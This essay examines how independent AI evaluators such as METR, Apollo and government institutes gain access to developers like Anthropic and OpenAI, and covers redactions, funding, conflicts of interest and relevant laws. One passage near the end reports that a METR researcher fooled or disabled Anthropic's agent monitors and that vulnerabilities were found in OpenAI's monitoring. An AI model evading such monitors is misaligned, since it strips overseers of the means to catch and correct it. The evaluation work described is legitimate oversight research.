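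This right was valuable in November, when Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could warn readers and describe the missing material in general terms. Readers therefore knew to put less trust in the conclusions that depended on it, but they couldn't judge whether Anthropic had needed to remove so much.

METR has also published a proposal that developers let outsiders examine their internal incidents, their ability to catch misbehaving agents, and how much AI is speeding up their research. If METR lists in advance the evidence it needs, the public can more easily notice when a company refuses to provide some of it.

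The day after METR's statement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic had promised such access in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and workspace and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

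As written, these terms are better than those of METR's earlier work with Anthropic. Previously, the company could veto the October review and redact any non-public information from the November assessment, which began in August. It can now redact only information in predefined categories. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them, so the improvement depends on how narrowly it defines and applies the categories.

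Anthropic compares the arrangement with that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. METR has similar access but not the same authority. It is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner acts for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot end the examination if it dislikes the questions.

Access also doesn't guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said the same day that evaluators need suitable expertise and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Solaiman added that outsiders may need a model's weights to reproduce a test. A second evaluator might therefore be unable to repeat METR's work, even with METR's full notes.

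### Money, jobs and future access

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. METR takes no money from developers but uses free tokens they provide.

METR probably does not depend heavily on the tokens financially. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI per working day at list prices. If each of the more than 25 technical staff METR lists used that much on 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be about $16 million, which METR could afford for several years.

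METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, however much money it has. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public products, but much of its most distinctive work would end. METR acknowledges that its public criticism of Anthropic's redactions could have this effect.

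Developers and evaluators also hire from the same small group of experts. Someone who hopes to join a company has a reason not to displease it, so METR had a colleague review the work of the team member who had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A reviewer can catch biased analysis but is less likely to notice a question the team member never asked.

The change to the work's scope matters more, because a company that can stop an evaluator from collecting evidence doesn't need a veto over the findings. When Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, METR had no unfavourable finding for it to suppress, and Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason for the change. But the public now has no independent evidence about that division, which would help show whether the company's spending matches its stated priorities.

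Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company socially, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for financial auditors applied to it.

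The objection about authority is correct, as the dropped check shows. The objection about size also has some force. Two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks is a little over half a year of one person's work, which is not much for examining one of the largest AI developers, though the permanent team of six is bigger. The social ties are a real conflict of interest, but METR's findings give little sign that they decided the outcome. Gyges wrote in September, and in November METR published the conclusion that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own threshold, which Anthropic had avoided saying publicly.

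METR's confidentiality rules protect developers' secrets but also limit what its staff can tell the public. METR (2026) said that only the researchers involved in an evaluation may see an unreleased model's output, and that colleagues refer to the model by an animal codename. Staff should base comments about developers only on public information. They should also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to something, since this could reveal what access it does have. A researcher worried by something inside a company therefore has to rely on METR's official reports to make it public, and the company may be able to redact those reports.

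METR has financial ties to other evaluators. AISI is one of its funders and also a partner, and the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays it for technical advice. METR and AISI are therefore not fully independent of each other, but agreement between their results is still useful evidence, especially where they use different tasks.

### Evaluators that developers pay

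Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in larger and more established industries. Companies routinely pay the accountants who audit them, although accounting firms work under legal duties and professional standards that do not yet exist for AI evaluation. Fees could also support many more evaluators than donations can.

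Anthropic's deal with Accenture shows the difficulty of funding evaluators independently of developers. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic, where they will attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. In announcing the deal, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist.

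According to Anthropic's October statement, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits that standard poorly because it has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, although with annual revenue of around $70 billion it could survive losing Anthropic's fees. METR does not fit it perfectly either, because it needs Anthropic's permission to do its work there.

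### The government institutes

Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so neither needs a developer's money, but both depend on developers for early access to closed models. The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, but it did not say in the announcement who could edit or withhold the results.

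The institutes also have no general power to delay a release. When a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, AISI could report that the check was incomplete but had no power to make OpenAI wait until it was finished.

Institutes can test open-weight models without these limits because they can download the weights. But they cannot use this method to study how a developer monitors its agents or how fast its research is moving.

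### What agreements and laws require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to check against. The commitments are voluntary.

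The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November, is weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. They set no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign. A company could keep this promise and still admit only evaluators it had chosen.

The European Union goes further. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the most capable models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched and found no suitable evaluator. Under the AI Act, which applies whether or not a developer signs the code, the European AI Office can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and demand access, and the European Commission can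 fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026. They cover investigations of compliance and serious risks, and do not create a permanent outside team at each company.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by reporting that they used none.

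In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Licensing could set minimum standards of competence and independence and stop developers from picking the most lenient evaluator. It could also exclude small nonprofits or let the government keep out its critics.

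Licensing also requires some agreement on what counts as competent work. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make claims about this risk that are precise enough for an auditor to check. A licence could therefore more easily certify that an evaluator has no conflicts of interest than that its conclusions are reliable.

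### Compulsory access and the case for secrecy

Evaluators working inside companies have already found problems that tests of a public model could not reveal. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic in the spring and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors for AI agents. But Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as it could with an AI agent. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

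Anthropic and OpenAI chose to allow these tests. The strongest argument for compulsory access is that a company with more to hide can refuse, withdraw without announcing it, or drop a check. So voluntary access tends to produce the least evidence about the companies that most need outside scrutiny. Congress could also demand specific records without creating a permanent system. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that it ask for METR's unredacted report.

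Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Anthropic says disclosing it could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details of computing and training. Disclosing methods that speed up one company's research would also help its competitors move faster, which would be bad for safety if AI is already advancing too fast. METR agrees that developers should be able to share technical details privately and check a report for accidental leaks.

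Each additional evaluator is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Evaluators with permanent access to several companies' secrets would be much more attractive targets.

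These arguments are stronger against publishing evidence than against letting an evaluator see it. A law could give evaluators full access and still protect details that would help a competitor or an attacker. That would prevent a company from dropping an inconvenient check, but readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra wants more of the evidence to be public because other researchers cannot develop safety standards from conclusions they cannot examine.

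When evidence is too risky to publish, a second team could assess it without seeing the first team's conclusions. If METR and another evaluator had independently estimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI, readers would have known how much the answer depended on METR's judgement, even with the same redactions.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Key details will be whether a company could still end an evaluator's access and who would decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.
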